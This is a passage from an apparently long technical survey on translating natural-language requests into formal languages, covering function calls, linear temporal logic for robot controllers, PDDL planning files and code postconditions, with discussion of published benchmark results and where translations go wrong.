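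The models averaged 0.87 for tool sequence similarity and 0.69 for argument consistency. On tasks that Yagubyan deliberately left vague, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings, argument consistency fell to 0.52. He concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, because it did not predict whether a run succeeded, whereas inconsistent choices of functions did.

That conclusion fits his tasks better than it fits booking a flight. Many of his arguments were search terms or messages, which can differ harmlessly. His measure penalizes a mismatch between "Alice" and "alice" as much as one between two different dates, so a few serious differences could easily go unnoticed among the harmless ones.

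### Long chains of calls

Wrong values are a bigger problem when a task requires many calls, because each result may become an argument of a later call. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FuncBenchGen, a program that invents sets of functions with names like `func_yep`. Each function takes certain numbers and returns another. The model gets some starting numbers and must find a target number by working out which functions to call and in what order. If it supplies a wrong number, the function returns a random wrong answer with no error message.

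GPT-5 completed 72.5% of the tasks that required 5 functions, 38.2% of those that required 10, and 15.0% of those that required 20. A model that handled each function correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would also complete about 15% of the 20-function tasks, so the 15.0% result is compatible with a fairly high success rate at each step.

All 6,054 of GPT-5's faulty calls named an existing function and had the right number of arguments. In about 80% of them, GPT-5 used a value it had not yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value for something it had already looked up. When Maekawa and colleagues had every function repeat all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate in one group of tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Repeating the values added no new information and didn't change the types in the schemas.

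The meaningless names make these tasks harder than most real ones, where a model can usually guess that a hotel's address comes from a hotel search. Newer models can probably manage much longer chains than GPT-5, which is from August 2025. But checking names and argument counts can't catch the kind of errors that occurred in these tasks.

### Calls in plain English

Some researchers argue that structured calls themselves cause errors. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had models choose functions by writing a list like this:

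```
Thinking: The customer wants to fly to Oslo.
Search flights – YES
Cancel a booking – NO
Talk to a human – NO
```

A simple program finds the lines marked YES and runs those functions. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the models chose exactly the right functions 87.5% of the time with these lists and 69.1% of the time with the providers' usual structured calls.

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy was 62.3% with lists and 47.4% with structured calls, and 11 of the models did better with lists. Structured calls produced 755 critical errors, such as output the software could not read, while lists produced 51.

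Two models account for 627 of the 755 errors. One of them, Mistral 7B, has no built-in support for structured calls, so its failure is weak evidence about models that do. The other 12 models made 128 errors with structured calls and at most 51 with lists, a much smaller but still clear difference.

The lists also differ from structured calls in more than notation. With the lists, a separate step chooses the functions, and the model writes down its thoughts first and has to consider every function by name. Any of these differences could explain part of the gain. Johnson and colleagues suggest several such causes, but neither experiment separates their effects.

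The lists also rely on a formal language. Explicit rules determine which lines are valid and what YES does, and a program applies those rules without a language model. The approach resembles the restricted English that Shin and colleagues had GPT-3 write. Neither experiment tested the hardest part of the job, supplying arguments, because none of the functions took any. A list can indicate a search for flights, but specifying a date and two airports would need further notation.

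### Training on the formal interface

Somma and colleagues found that GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points from lists and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points worse with them. They suggest that developers have trained these models so heavily on structured calls that plain English no longer has an advantage. If so, models struggle with JSON because they have had too little practice with it, not because it is formal. GPT-4's difficulties with AMR graphs had a similar explanation.

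Johnson and colleagues' results fit this idea. Open models gained 26.1 points from lists, while closed models gained only 10.6, and companies with closed models often spend more on training for structured calls. But comparing the two experiments shows that Gemini's reversal is poor evidence for the idea. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Structured, 2025 | List, 2025 | Structured, 2026 | List, 2026 |
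|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 95 | 82.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 | 18.8 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 90 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

Gemini was about as good at structured calls in both experiments, but its accuracy with lists fell by half in the second. Training on structured calls doesn't explain why it did so well with lists in the first. Part of the reason may be that Somma and colleagues had incomplete data for Gemini. Claude's sharp drop on structured calls probably has more to do with how their software connected to the model than with the model itself, a possibility they also raise. With swings this large, GPT-5's small gain in both experiments is better evidence for the effect of training than Gemini's reversal.

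### Whether function calls are a formal semantics

One could argue that function definitions are the formal semantics of today's assistants, because a request can change something in the world only if the model turns it into a call. This holds for the calls, since the code behind `search_direct_flight` determines exactly what the call does, much as Woods's procedures gave LUNAR's expressions their meaning.

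Function calling leaves the user's request unformalized. A semantics for English would need rules that lead from a sentence to its meaning, but the model turns a request into a call without such rules. Two different requests may even produce the same call, because the same search can serve a traveler who wants the cheapest flight to Oslo and one who wants the fastest.

The function definitions do fix which actions are available. If no function cancels a booking, the model can't cancel one, however badly it misreads the traveler. That protection doesn't depend on the model, but it does depend on which functions are provided. A flight search allows very little, while a function that runs any command on a computer allows almost anything the computer can do.

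Within that set, the model chooses the function and the values. Developers can leave fewer choices to the model. For example, a function that takes a destination and a latest arrival time, and books the cheapest matching flight, would compare prices in ordinary code instead of leaving that to the model. But it wouldn't work for a traveler who wanted the cheapest flight with a checked bag unless somebody added another argument.

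## Translating instructions into temporal logic

A function call describes a single action at a single moment, whereas an instruction like "Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry" restricts everything a robot does over a stretch of time. Engineers state such requirements in temporal logics, which are formal languages for describing how things change. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed a widely used one, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

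### Four operators

LTL formulas contain propositions, statements that can be true at one moment and false at another. Let *kitchen* stand for "the robot is in the kitchen" and *dry* for "the floor is dry". Time runs in steps and never ends, and a trace lists which propositions are true at each step. Four operators relate the steps to one another (¬ means "not"):

| Operator | Example | When the example is true |
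|---|---|---|
| X, next | X dry | The floor is dry at the next step |
| F, eventually | F dry | The floor is dry now or at some later step |
| G, always | G ¬kitchen | The robot is out of the kitchen now and at every later step |
| U, until | ¬kitchen U dry | The floor is dry now or at some later step, and the robot is out of the kitchen at every step before that |

Masini, Viganò and Volpe (2009), in *A History of Until*, call until "notoriously difficult" because it combines a claim about some moment with a claim about every moment before it. Exactly stated, A U B is true at step i if there is a step k ≥ i such that

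B is true at k, and A is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k

### The wet floor

The formula ¬kitchen U dry uses what logicians call the strong until, which requires that the floor does dry at some point. The weak until, written W, doesn't require this. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) defines it in terms of the strong one, with ∨ for "or":

A W B = (A U B) ∨ G A

So the weak formula is also true if the robot simply stays out of the kitchen forever.

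| What happens | ¬kitchen U dry | ¬kitchen W dry |
|---|---|---|
| The floor dries at step 3 and the robot enters at step 4 | True | True |
| The robot enters at step 2 and the floor dries at step 3 | False | False |
| The floor never dries and the robot never enters | False | True |

The English sentence fits both formulas, but the choice between them can change what a machine does. If nothing the robot does can make the floor dry, a program that looks for a way to satisfy the strong formula will report that the instruction is impossible. If the robot controls the heating, the program may turn it up to dry the floor. Most people who give this instruction would be surprised by either result.

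Under both formulas, once the floor has been dry for a single step, the robot may enter the kitchen at any later time, even if the floor is wet again. If the speaker wants the robot to stay out whenever the floor is wet, the correct formula is G (¬dry → ¬kitchen).

Engineering requirements have the same problem. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step as the request, in the next step, or at any later step:

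G (request → grant)

G (request → X grant)

G (request → X F grant)

Whether each formula is right depends on what the writer assumed. Andresel and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully evaluate whether a translation has the right meaning, because there is no authoritative answer to compare it with.

### From a sentence to a controller

Engineers take this trouble because a program can work out from an LTL formula how to satisfy it. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a system that turns a typed sentence into a controller, the program that steers a vehicle. The software first divides the vehicle's possible states, such as its positions, into a finite number of cells and works out which cells each command can lead to. When somebody types a requirement, the system does the following:

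1. A language model translates the sentence into LTL.
2. A program with a fixed grammar turns the formula back into English. It writes G A as "always A holds" and A U B as "A holds until B holds".
3. The user confirms that this sentence is what they meant.
4. A program called Spot turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a trace and accepts it only if it satisfies the formula.
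5. The software combines the automaton with the cells and computes a controller, which engineers call synthesis.

The automaton for the wet-floor instruction needs only three states. It starts in "waiting" and stays there while the floor is wet and the robot is out of the kitchen. The automaton moves to "done" when the floor dries, or to "failed" if the robot enters while the floor is still wet, and then stays in that state. The automata for the two kinds of until differ only in whether they accept a trace that stays in "waiting" forever.

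Synthesis then searches for starting cells from which the right commands always produce an accepted trace, whichever of the possible cells each command leads to. If the vehicle starts in one of these cells, the controller provably satisfies the formula, provided that the cells represent the real vehicle correctly. But there is no proof that the formula is what the user wanted. That depends on the model's translation and the user's confirmation.

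Bayat and colleagues tested the system on instructions for a two-wheeled vehicle that moves among colored regions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of the instructions into the correct formula. The synthesis software found a controller for 97.27% of the correctly translated instructions it supports, and every controller satisfied its formula. Nearly all the failures therefore happened before synthesis, the step that comes with a proof.

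The back-translation is meant to catch such failures. Its fixed grammar helps because a language model explaining its own formula may describe the intended formula instead of the one it produced. Bayat and colleagues also show the user a model's explanation, but they base the confirmation only on the fixed-grammar translation.

The grammar doesn't help with the wet floor, though, because it renders the strong formula with the phrase "holds until", which is as ambiguous as the original instruction. A user who never meant to require a dry floor would therefore probably confirm the formula. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user confirmation to future work, and whether people judge formulas correctly is a separate question.

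### When two formulas mean the same

Researchers measure how often a model translates correctly by testing whether its formula is semantically equivalent to a reference formula, which means that exactly the same traces satisfy both. Comparing the text isn't enough because an instruction can have more than one correct translation. For example, "Never enter the kitchen" could become G ¬kitchen or ¬F kitchen.

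A program can check this even though there are infinitely many traces. Given two formulas, Spot searches for a trace that satisfies one but not the other. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. Every trace that satisfies the strong kitchen formula also satisfies the weak one. But the trace in which the floor never dries and the robot never enters satisfies only the weak one, so the two aren't equivalent.

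The check works only if both formulas use the same names for propositions. If one has *dry* and the other has *floor_dry*, the program treats them as unrelated. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a related logic about what groups of agents can bring about, lets the models being tested choose their own names. Partly for this reason, it uses language models as judges.

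### Connecting the names to things

A formula must also use names defined in the robot's software. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates three tasks. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe actions or conditions with placeholders, translation turns the resulting sentence into a formula, and grounding replaces the placeholders with names from the software.

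An example in *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." After lifting and translation, this becomes

F (prop1 ∧ F prop2)

The structure is right, but the robot can't act on "prop1". Its software has a *search* action and a *deliver* action, and it knows about a *backpack* and a *loading_dock* but no bookbag and no place called shipping. The grounded formula is

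F (search(backpack) ∧ F deliver(backpack, loading_dock))

Tests of two systems from 2023 show how much harder grounding was than translation. NL2TL used a GPT model for lifting and a smaller trained model for translation, and it had no grounding step. Lang2LTL grounded phrases by comparing them with entries in a database of known places and objects. English and colleagues tested both in three simulated settings, using a GPT model to do the grounding for NL2TL. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas, first for structure alone and then for structure and names together.

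| System | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 98.7 → 60.1 | 95.0 → 54.4 | 99.0 → 46.2 |
| Lang2LTL | 100 → 73.6 | 100 → 59.0 | 100 → 38.8 |
| GinSign | 100 → 98.3 | 100 → 93.4 | 100 → 95.0 |

The warehouse was hard because its sentences describe objects indirectly, for example "the glass for alcoholic beverage" for *wine_glass*. GinSign did much better by having a small trained model choose from lists. The model first picks an action the software offers, then considers only objects and places of the type that action takes. This guarantees that the names exist and fit together, but they may still be the wrong ones. GinSign was trained on the same three settings, and English and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect larger systems or ones that change.

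General language models have also had trouble with names. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) gave models requirements from 13 technical fields, together with definitions such as "p: lane departure detected". Given five worked examples, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an equivalent formula for only 13% to 15% of the requirements. Their most common error was using names that didn't match the definitions or making up new ones.

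These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make this mistake less. Even when GPT-5 made mistakes in the long chains of function calls, for instance, it never named a function that did not exist. The system that Quansah and Bonnah trained for the task got 27.8% right, but only 19.3% when trained without the definitions.

### Forty-three templates and 1,475 formulas

The scores near 100% for structure come from a benchmark with only 43 templates. Each template is a formula with blanks for the propositions. English and colleagues produced thousands of sentences by filling in the blanks and varying the descriptions of actions and objects. They got the best scores with a small model that they fine-tuned for the task and gave correctly lifted sentences. These scores show that a model can learn a few dozen patterns very well.

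Bayat and colleagues built a more varied test by having Spot generate random formulas. They discarded any that were contradictory, always true or equivalent to one they already had, which left 897. They then added 578 equivalent versions that place the negations differently, for a total of 1,475. A fixed grammar turned each formula into stilted English, and three language models each paraphrased the result. This gave four sentences per formula, or 5,900 sentence-formula pairs.

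They also ran current models on the older templates. The table gives the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with a few (few-shot).

| Model | Zero-shot, new benchmark | Zero-shot, older templates | Few-shot, new benchmark | Few-shot, older templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.69 | 69.05 | 68.98 | 76.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.78 | 73.81 | 66.75 | 73.81 |
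| GPT-5.4 | 59.03 | 71.43 | 59.44 | 73.81 |
| Mistral Medium | 51.31 | 61.90 | 53.53 | 66.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.54 | 66.67 | 46.73 | 69.05 |

Some of the strongest models of early 2026 did much worse on the older templates than a small model from years before. This may be partly because the reference formulas follow conventions that a model can't infer from the sentence alone. For example, one template requires prop_3 to hold if prop_1 held two steps earlier and prop_2 held one step earlier. Its reference formula begins with G, which makes the rule apply at every step, but the sentence doesn't include "always". A fine-tuned model can learn from examples to add the G.

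The worked examples in Bayat and colleagues' own prompt follow a different convention. They translate "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as

prop_1 → G prop_2

Without a G at the front, this formula applies only if prop_1 is true at the first step. Many readers would take the sentence to cover any moment when prop_1 becomes true. A model that translated it that way would get no credit, so some errors on both benchmarks may be reasonable interpretations.

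Accuracy on the new benchmark fell as the formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues estimated how several measures of complexity were related to success, holding the others constant. Automaton size had the strongest relation. When the automaton was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a correct translation were multiplied by about 0.44 (e^(−0.815)), which would lower a 67% chance of success to about 47%. Sentence length was significantly related to success for only one of the five models, so the models' main difficulty was apparently the logic.

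Random formulas are a harsh test because some have as many as 80 operators and propositions, and few people would give a robot instructions like that. The prompt also told the models to write only the formula, which may have kept some from working through the sentence first.

### What happened to the paraphrases

The three models that paraphrased the sentences had strict instructions to preserve the exact logical meaning. After the test, Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that none of the five models had translated correctly and changed the wording where they thought it necessary. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9.28 points without worked examples and by 10.65 points with them.

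Many of the apparent translation errors therefore probably came from the paraphrase. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a model that translates it faithfully produces a formula that doesn't match the reference. Studies that use one model to reword requests and then count another model's changed answers as mistakes run the same risk. The risk is probably smaller for ordinary requests, which are easier to paraphrase than nested logic. For example, all the reworded function-calling requests that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor checked had kept their meaning.

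The review covered only sentences that every model had failed, so rewriting them could only raise the scores. It also missed any distorted paraphrase that at least one model happened to translate into the expected formula.

### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Some systems ensure that the output is at least valid LTL. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) masks every token that would break the grammar, as constrained decoding does for JSON, but during training as well as generation. The model chooses among at most 20 tokens at each step, compared with more than 32,000 without the mask.

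With 2,000 training examples, it translated 99.1% to 99.9% of the sentences correctly on three older collections, but these contain only 39, 142 and 188 different formulas. When trained on two of the collections and tested on the third, it scored between 21.2% and 63.2%. It still did better than NL2TL in each case, so the grammar helped, but neither system had learned to translate sentences in general.

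The same researchers found a subtle error in the lifting step. A GPT model that was supposed to replace phrases with placeholders also edited the sentence and dropped the word "eventually", which the translator needed to choose the right operator.

Quansah and Bonnah's system makes a limited check of meaning by rejecting formulas that no trace can satisfy and formulas that every trace satisfies, since neither could be a sensible requirement. Of its wrong formulas, 71.6% still passed. The researchers examined 100 of these by hand. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 confused the strong until with the weak one or with release, a related operator.

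Some of those 28 may not have been misreadings. A plain "until" in a requirement can mean either U or W, so a system that writes W where the reference formula has U may still match a possible meaning of the English.

### Real requirements

People seldom write requirements by filling in templates. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from seven real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted equivalent formulas. A single attempt was correct 63% of the time for GPT-5 mini, the weakest model, and 83% for GPT-5.2, the strongest.

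These scores are higher than those on the random formulas, although the models are mostly older. The requirements were simpler, and the human judges were more flexible than an automatic comparison with one reference. The models also made up their own propositions instead of having to match the names in an existing system, so the results don't measure grounding. With only 15 requirements, one easy or difficult sentence changes a model's score by several points.

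GPT-5.2 was also the least consistent model. Its formulas for the same requirement matched in only 37% of pairs, compared with 67% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Newcomb and Ochoa counted two formulas as matching only if they had the same structure, and several of GPT-5.2's mismatched formulas meant the same thing.

The models did worst on a rule that allows manual override except during two special conditions, EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the formulas were correct. A typical wrong one, with descriptive names in place of its letters, was

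G ((automatic ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_allowed)

This requires the system to allow manual override when neither condition is present. But an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. During EMCON, the "if" part is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system allows an override. It leaves out the prohibition, which would need a rule such as

G ((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_allowed)

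The models made a similar omission with a short, nontechnical requirement that only the person who started a call can talk while everyone else listens. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both, and only 27% were correct. By contrast, all 30 attempts at a longer requirement, about retrying a failed call setup until one of several things happens, were correct, probably because its wording closely follows the structure of an LTL formula.

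## Translating instructions into planning languages

An LTL formula states only what must hold over time. A planning language lists the actions a machine can take and what each action changes, so a program called a planner can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The standard planning language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced in 1998.

### A delivery in PDDL

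Suppose a customer types "Bring my parcel from Bergen to Oslo", and the company's only truck is in Oslo. PDDL splits the task into two files. The domain file describes what is possible in general and has an entry for each kind of action, such as driving:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?a ?b - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?a) (road ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?b) (not (at ?t ?a))))
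```

A truck can drive from city a to city b if it is at a and a road leads from a to b. Afterwards it is at b and no longer at a. Similar entries define loading and unloading. The problem file describes this particular delivery, with its objects, initial state and goal:

```
(:objects truck1 - truck  parcel1 - package  oslo bergen - city)
(:init (at truck1 oslo) (at parcel1 bergen)
       (road oslo bergen) (road bergen oslo))
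(:goal (at parcel1 oslo))
```

From the two files, a planner can work out a plan:

```
(drive truck1 oslo bergen)
(load parcel1 truck1 bergen)
(drive truck1 bergen oslo)
(unload parcel1 truck1 oslo)
```

Formally, a state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has a set of preconditions, a set add(a) of facts that it makes true and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. If the preconditions are all in s, the action leads to the state

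γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The first drive action removes (at truck1 oslo) and adds (at truck1 bergen). A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state contains every goal fact. A program, commonly VAL, can check this by going through the plan line by line, which is usually much easier than finding the plan.

PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the instruction is to deliver a parcel from Bergen to Oslo and someone forgets to include the road, the planner will report that the delivery is impossible. If someone writes by mistake that the parcel starts in Oslo, the planner will return an empty plan because the goal is already true. The second mistake is worse because the planner doesn't report a problem.

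### Translating plans and guessing them

Writing these files takes expertise that most users don't have. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to write the problem file. A human expert still writes the domain file, which stays the same for every task of one kind, and supplies one example of a task description with its problem file. GPT-4 then translates the new description into a problem file, a planner solves the problem, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

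GPT-4 planned poorly on its own. In one task with five stacked blocks, it put block b3 on b5 and two steps later also put b2 on b5, although the description allowed only one block on top of another. Across 140 tasks in seven domains, it found a correct plan for 24 by itself and for 97 with the planner. A planner can also search for the plan with the lowest travel cost. When a home robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can, the planner had it deal with the can on the way, for a travel cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, for a travel cost of 31.

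Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, the system solved none of the 20 tasks, and Liu and colleagues mention files that left out connections between tiles. Without the worked example, the system solved no tasks in any domain.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, agreed that models could not plan reliably but thought translation was too small a role for them. A planner can only handle problems that fit its language, and it may take a long time to solve hard ones. In their design, the model guesses a plan, separate programs check it, and the model tries again using the errors they report. In tests with up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL, this approach solved 82% of block-stacking tasks and 70% of logistics tasks. The model can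 also help an expert write the domain file.

Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that language models can't plan was reasonable given the evidence at the time. GPT-4 produced working plans for only about 12% of tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 block-stacking tasks, but none of them when the actions and objects had misleading names, a change that makes no difference to a planner. They also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. That argument is weaker against reasoning models, which can generate more tokens for harder problems.

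As with the controllers built from LTL formulas, the guarantee in both designs covers only what is in the files, not the translation.

### Solvable but wrong

A solvable file may still be a bad translation. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models a domain file and an English description, then compared the resulting problem file with a correct one. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL, 94.4% were solvable, and 24.8% described the right task, so about three in four solvable files were wrong.

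As with LTL formulas, two files can both be correct even if their text differs. They may use different names for the objects, or include goal facts that make no difference. In the delivery example, the truck cannot remove a road, so adding the road to the goal does not change the task. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that compares two files by first adding to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the task is finished. It then turns both files into graphs of objects and facts, and checks whether the objects can be matched one to one so that the graphs are identical.

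Much of the gap came from the models adding object types in two of the three domains, which don't use them, probably because the models had seen other versions of these domains in training. Accuracy rose a great deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The 24.8% is a fair measure of how often GPT-4o wrote a correct file, but the model misunderstood the description in far fewer than the remaining 75.2% of cases.

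### Goals from video-game testers

Some applications need only the goal translated. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) comes from Filuta AI, a company that uses planning to test video games. The game provides the initial state for each test, and experts write the domain file once, but someone has to state a new goal for every test.

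Employees of the company wrote 90 goals, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain files. Half of the goals, such as "hide under a staircase" and "perform 3 headshots in a row", could not be expressed in the domain provided, and the prompt told the models to say so when this happened. Six models from mid-2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate. Only one response contained invalid syntax.

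The reported accuracies imply 33 wrong responses out of 540. In 18 of these, a model invented a goal when no goal could express the request. This is the worst kind of error because the planner may well find a plan for the invented goal. If a model translated a request for three headshots in a row into the goal of eliminating three bots, the test could pass without any headshots.

These invented goals were more common before Balyo and colleagues added to the prompt a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. The high accuracy therefore depends partly on careful prompting. Many of the expressible goals were also already close to PDDL, such as long lists assigning each cocktail to a numbered glass. The company has an interest in good results, and it counted any statement that a goal was inexpressible as correct, without checking the model's reason.

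### Checking and repairing the files

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to catch bad translations automatically. It accepts a problem file only if the file parses, fits the domain file, and leads to a plan that passes validation by VAL. A language model critic must also judge that the file matches the description. If a check fails, the model that wrote the file gets the errors and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

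The best evidence of progress comes from the first attempts, before any repair. On about 60 tasks from Planetarium, with no worked example, the percentage of files that described the right task was:

| Model | First attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini was small even when it was new, so its size explains part of this difference. But translating short, complete descriptions into basic PDDL is now close to solved.

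Repair helped the files pass the checks more than it made them correct. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of files that passed the checks on the Planetarium tasks rose from 33.3% to 50.0%, while the share that described the right task rose from 18.3% to 26.7%. On logistics tasks and two other kinds of task, repair moved some files further from the reference files, and the share that matched fell from 66.7% to 56.7%.

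The critic's errors were part of the problem. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 files by hand, and the critic's verdicts matched theirs on 13, barely more than the 12 expected from a coin toss. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 files that misrepresented the description and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

Tasks with durations and quantities were harder, even for the stronger models. The system accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files for such tasks, but only 6.7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. This comparison is strict, so a file can fail it and still describe the task correctly. But some differences matter. Rosa and colleagues found files that left out the quantity to minimize. If a customer wants a delivery that uses as little fuel as possible and the file doesn't mention fuel, VAL will accept a wasteful plan.

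The English in these tests is also easier to translate than most real requests. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, point out that benchmark descriptions often correspond to PDDL fact by fact, which real requests seldom do. If a person says that direct roads connect all 100 cities in a region, that sentence becomes 9,900 facts in the delivery domain, one for each direction between each pair of cities. Jiang and colleagues found that models don't always handle descriptions that expand like this. They got better results by asking the model for a program that generates the PDDL, which for the roads would need only a short loop.

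### Planning without a planner

The case for translation assumed that models can't plan, which is no longer true of the best ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a planning competition. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks to stack. The planners had 30 minutes for each task, and the language models had no access to tools. In a second version of each task, random strings replaced all the names. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

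| | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

LAMA is a common baseline in such studies. Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, was the best of the three planners tested. Gemini solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and the two did well in different domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks.

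The random names test whether a model relies on what words like "truck" suggest. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with them, so it evidently relied on those suggestions a good deal. Gemini solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure, so it may have been recalling similar tasks from training. But recognition can't explain most of its success, because it solved 7 fewer tasks overall in those four domains and 7 fewer in the four it never recognized.

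The planners needed far less computing power. Each ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the tasks it solved typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy, even when they solve as many tasks. The researchers tested only whether a plan works, and they write that planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

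Gemini matched the planners at searching for a plan, but the experiment still used a formal language to state the tasks and check the plans. Every task came as a pair of PDDL files, so the models didn't have to work out the actions, initial state and goal from a person's request. VAL then checked every plan, and the researchers discarded those that failed. Without VAL, a company using Gemini would not know which 245 of its 360 plans work.

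The result therefore weakens one reason for translating a request into PDDL, which is that only a planner can solve the problem. The same reason applied to the logic puzzles that GPT-4o could not solve without a solver. The result does not weaken the other reason, which is that a program can check the plan when the problem is stated formally.

### Plans from plain English

Testing whether a model can plan without any PDDL would require giving it requests in people's own words, with no formal files and no feedback from a checker. Researchers could still score the plans afterwards against a hidden formal version of each request. Such a test would count misunderstood requests as well as bad plans, and would show how often a user receives a plan that looks fine but fails.

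*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares direct planning by language models with a system that writes PDDL and passes it to a planner. Direct planning was competitive in a travel domain but much worse on block-stacking tasks. The block-stacking tasks used disguised names, which are especially hard for language models, so the results are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests.

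*PDDLCoder* (2026) uses a broader benchmark, with 711 problems in 23 domains and simulated environments that test whether a plan works. The best direct planner solved 74.5% of the problems, while adapted versions of earlier translation systems solved at most 45.3%. This reverses the 2023 result, in which GPT-4 did far better with a planner than without one. But the PDDLCoder system, in which a model writes PDDL, tests it with outside tools and revises it, did better than both the direct planners and the earlier translation systems. The comparison comes from the team that built both PDDLCoder and the benchmark.

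The best direct planner still failed on about a quarter of the problems. The simulated environments showed which ones, but a person with only the request and the plan would have had to find the mistakes by reading.

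## Translating requests into code and checkable specifications

Mistakes are even harder to find by reading a program than by reading a plan, and language models now write a lot of code that nobody reads closely. In Lahiri's example, a user types "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

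A typical model, according to Lahiri, writes a function that keeps one copy. If the user wanted [1, 3, 4], the function is wrong, but it looks right and runs without an error. A postcondition, which is a statement that must be true whenever a function finishes, can settle which meaning applies. For the second meaning, Lahiri writes it in Python as two assertions, which are checks that stop the program if they fail. In logical notation, they amount to

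∀x (x ∈ result → count(x) = 1)

∀x (count(x) = 1 → x ∈ result)

where ∈ means "is in" and count(x) is the number of times x occurs in the original list.

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original list to be in the result. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first line because 2 occurs twice in the original.

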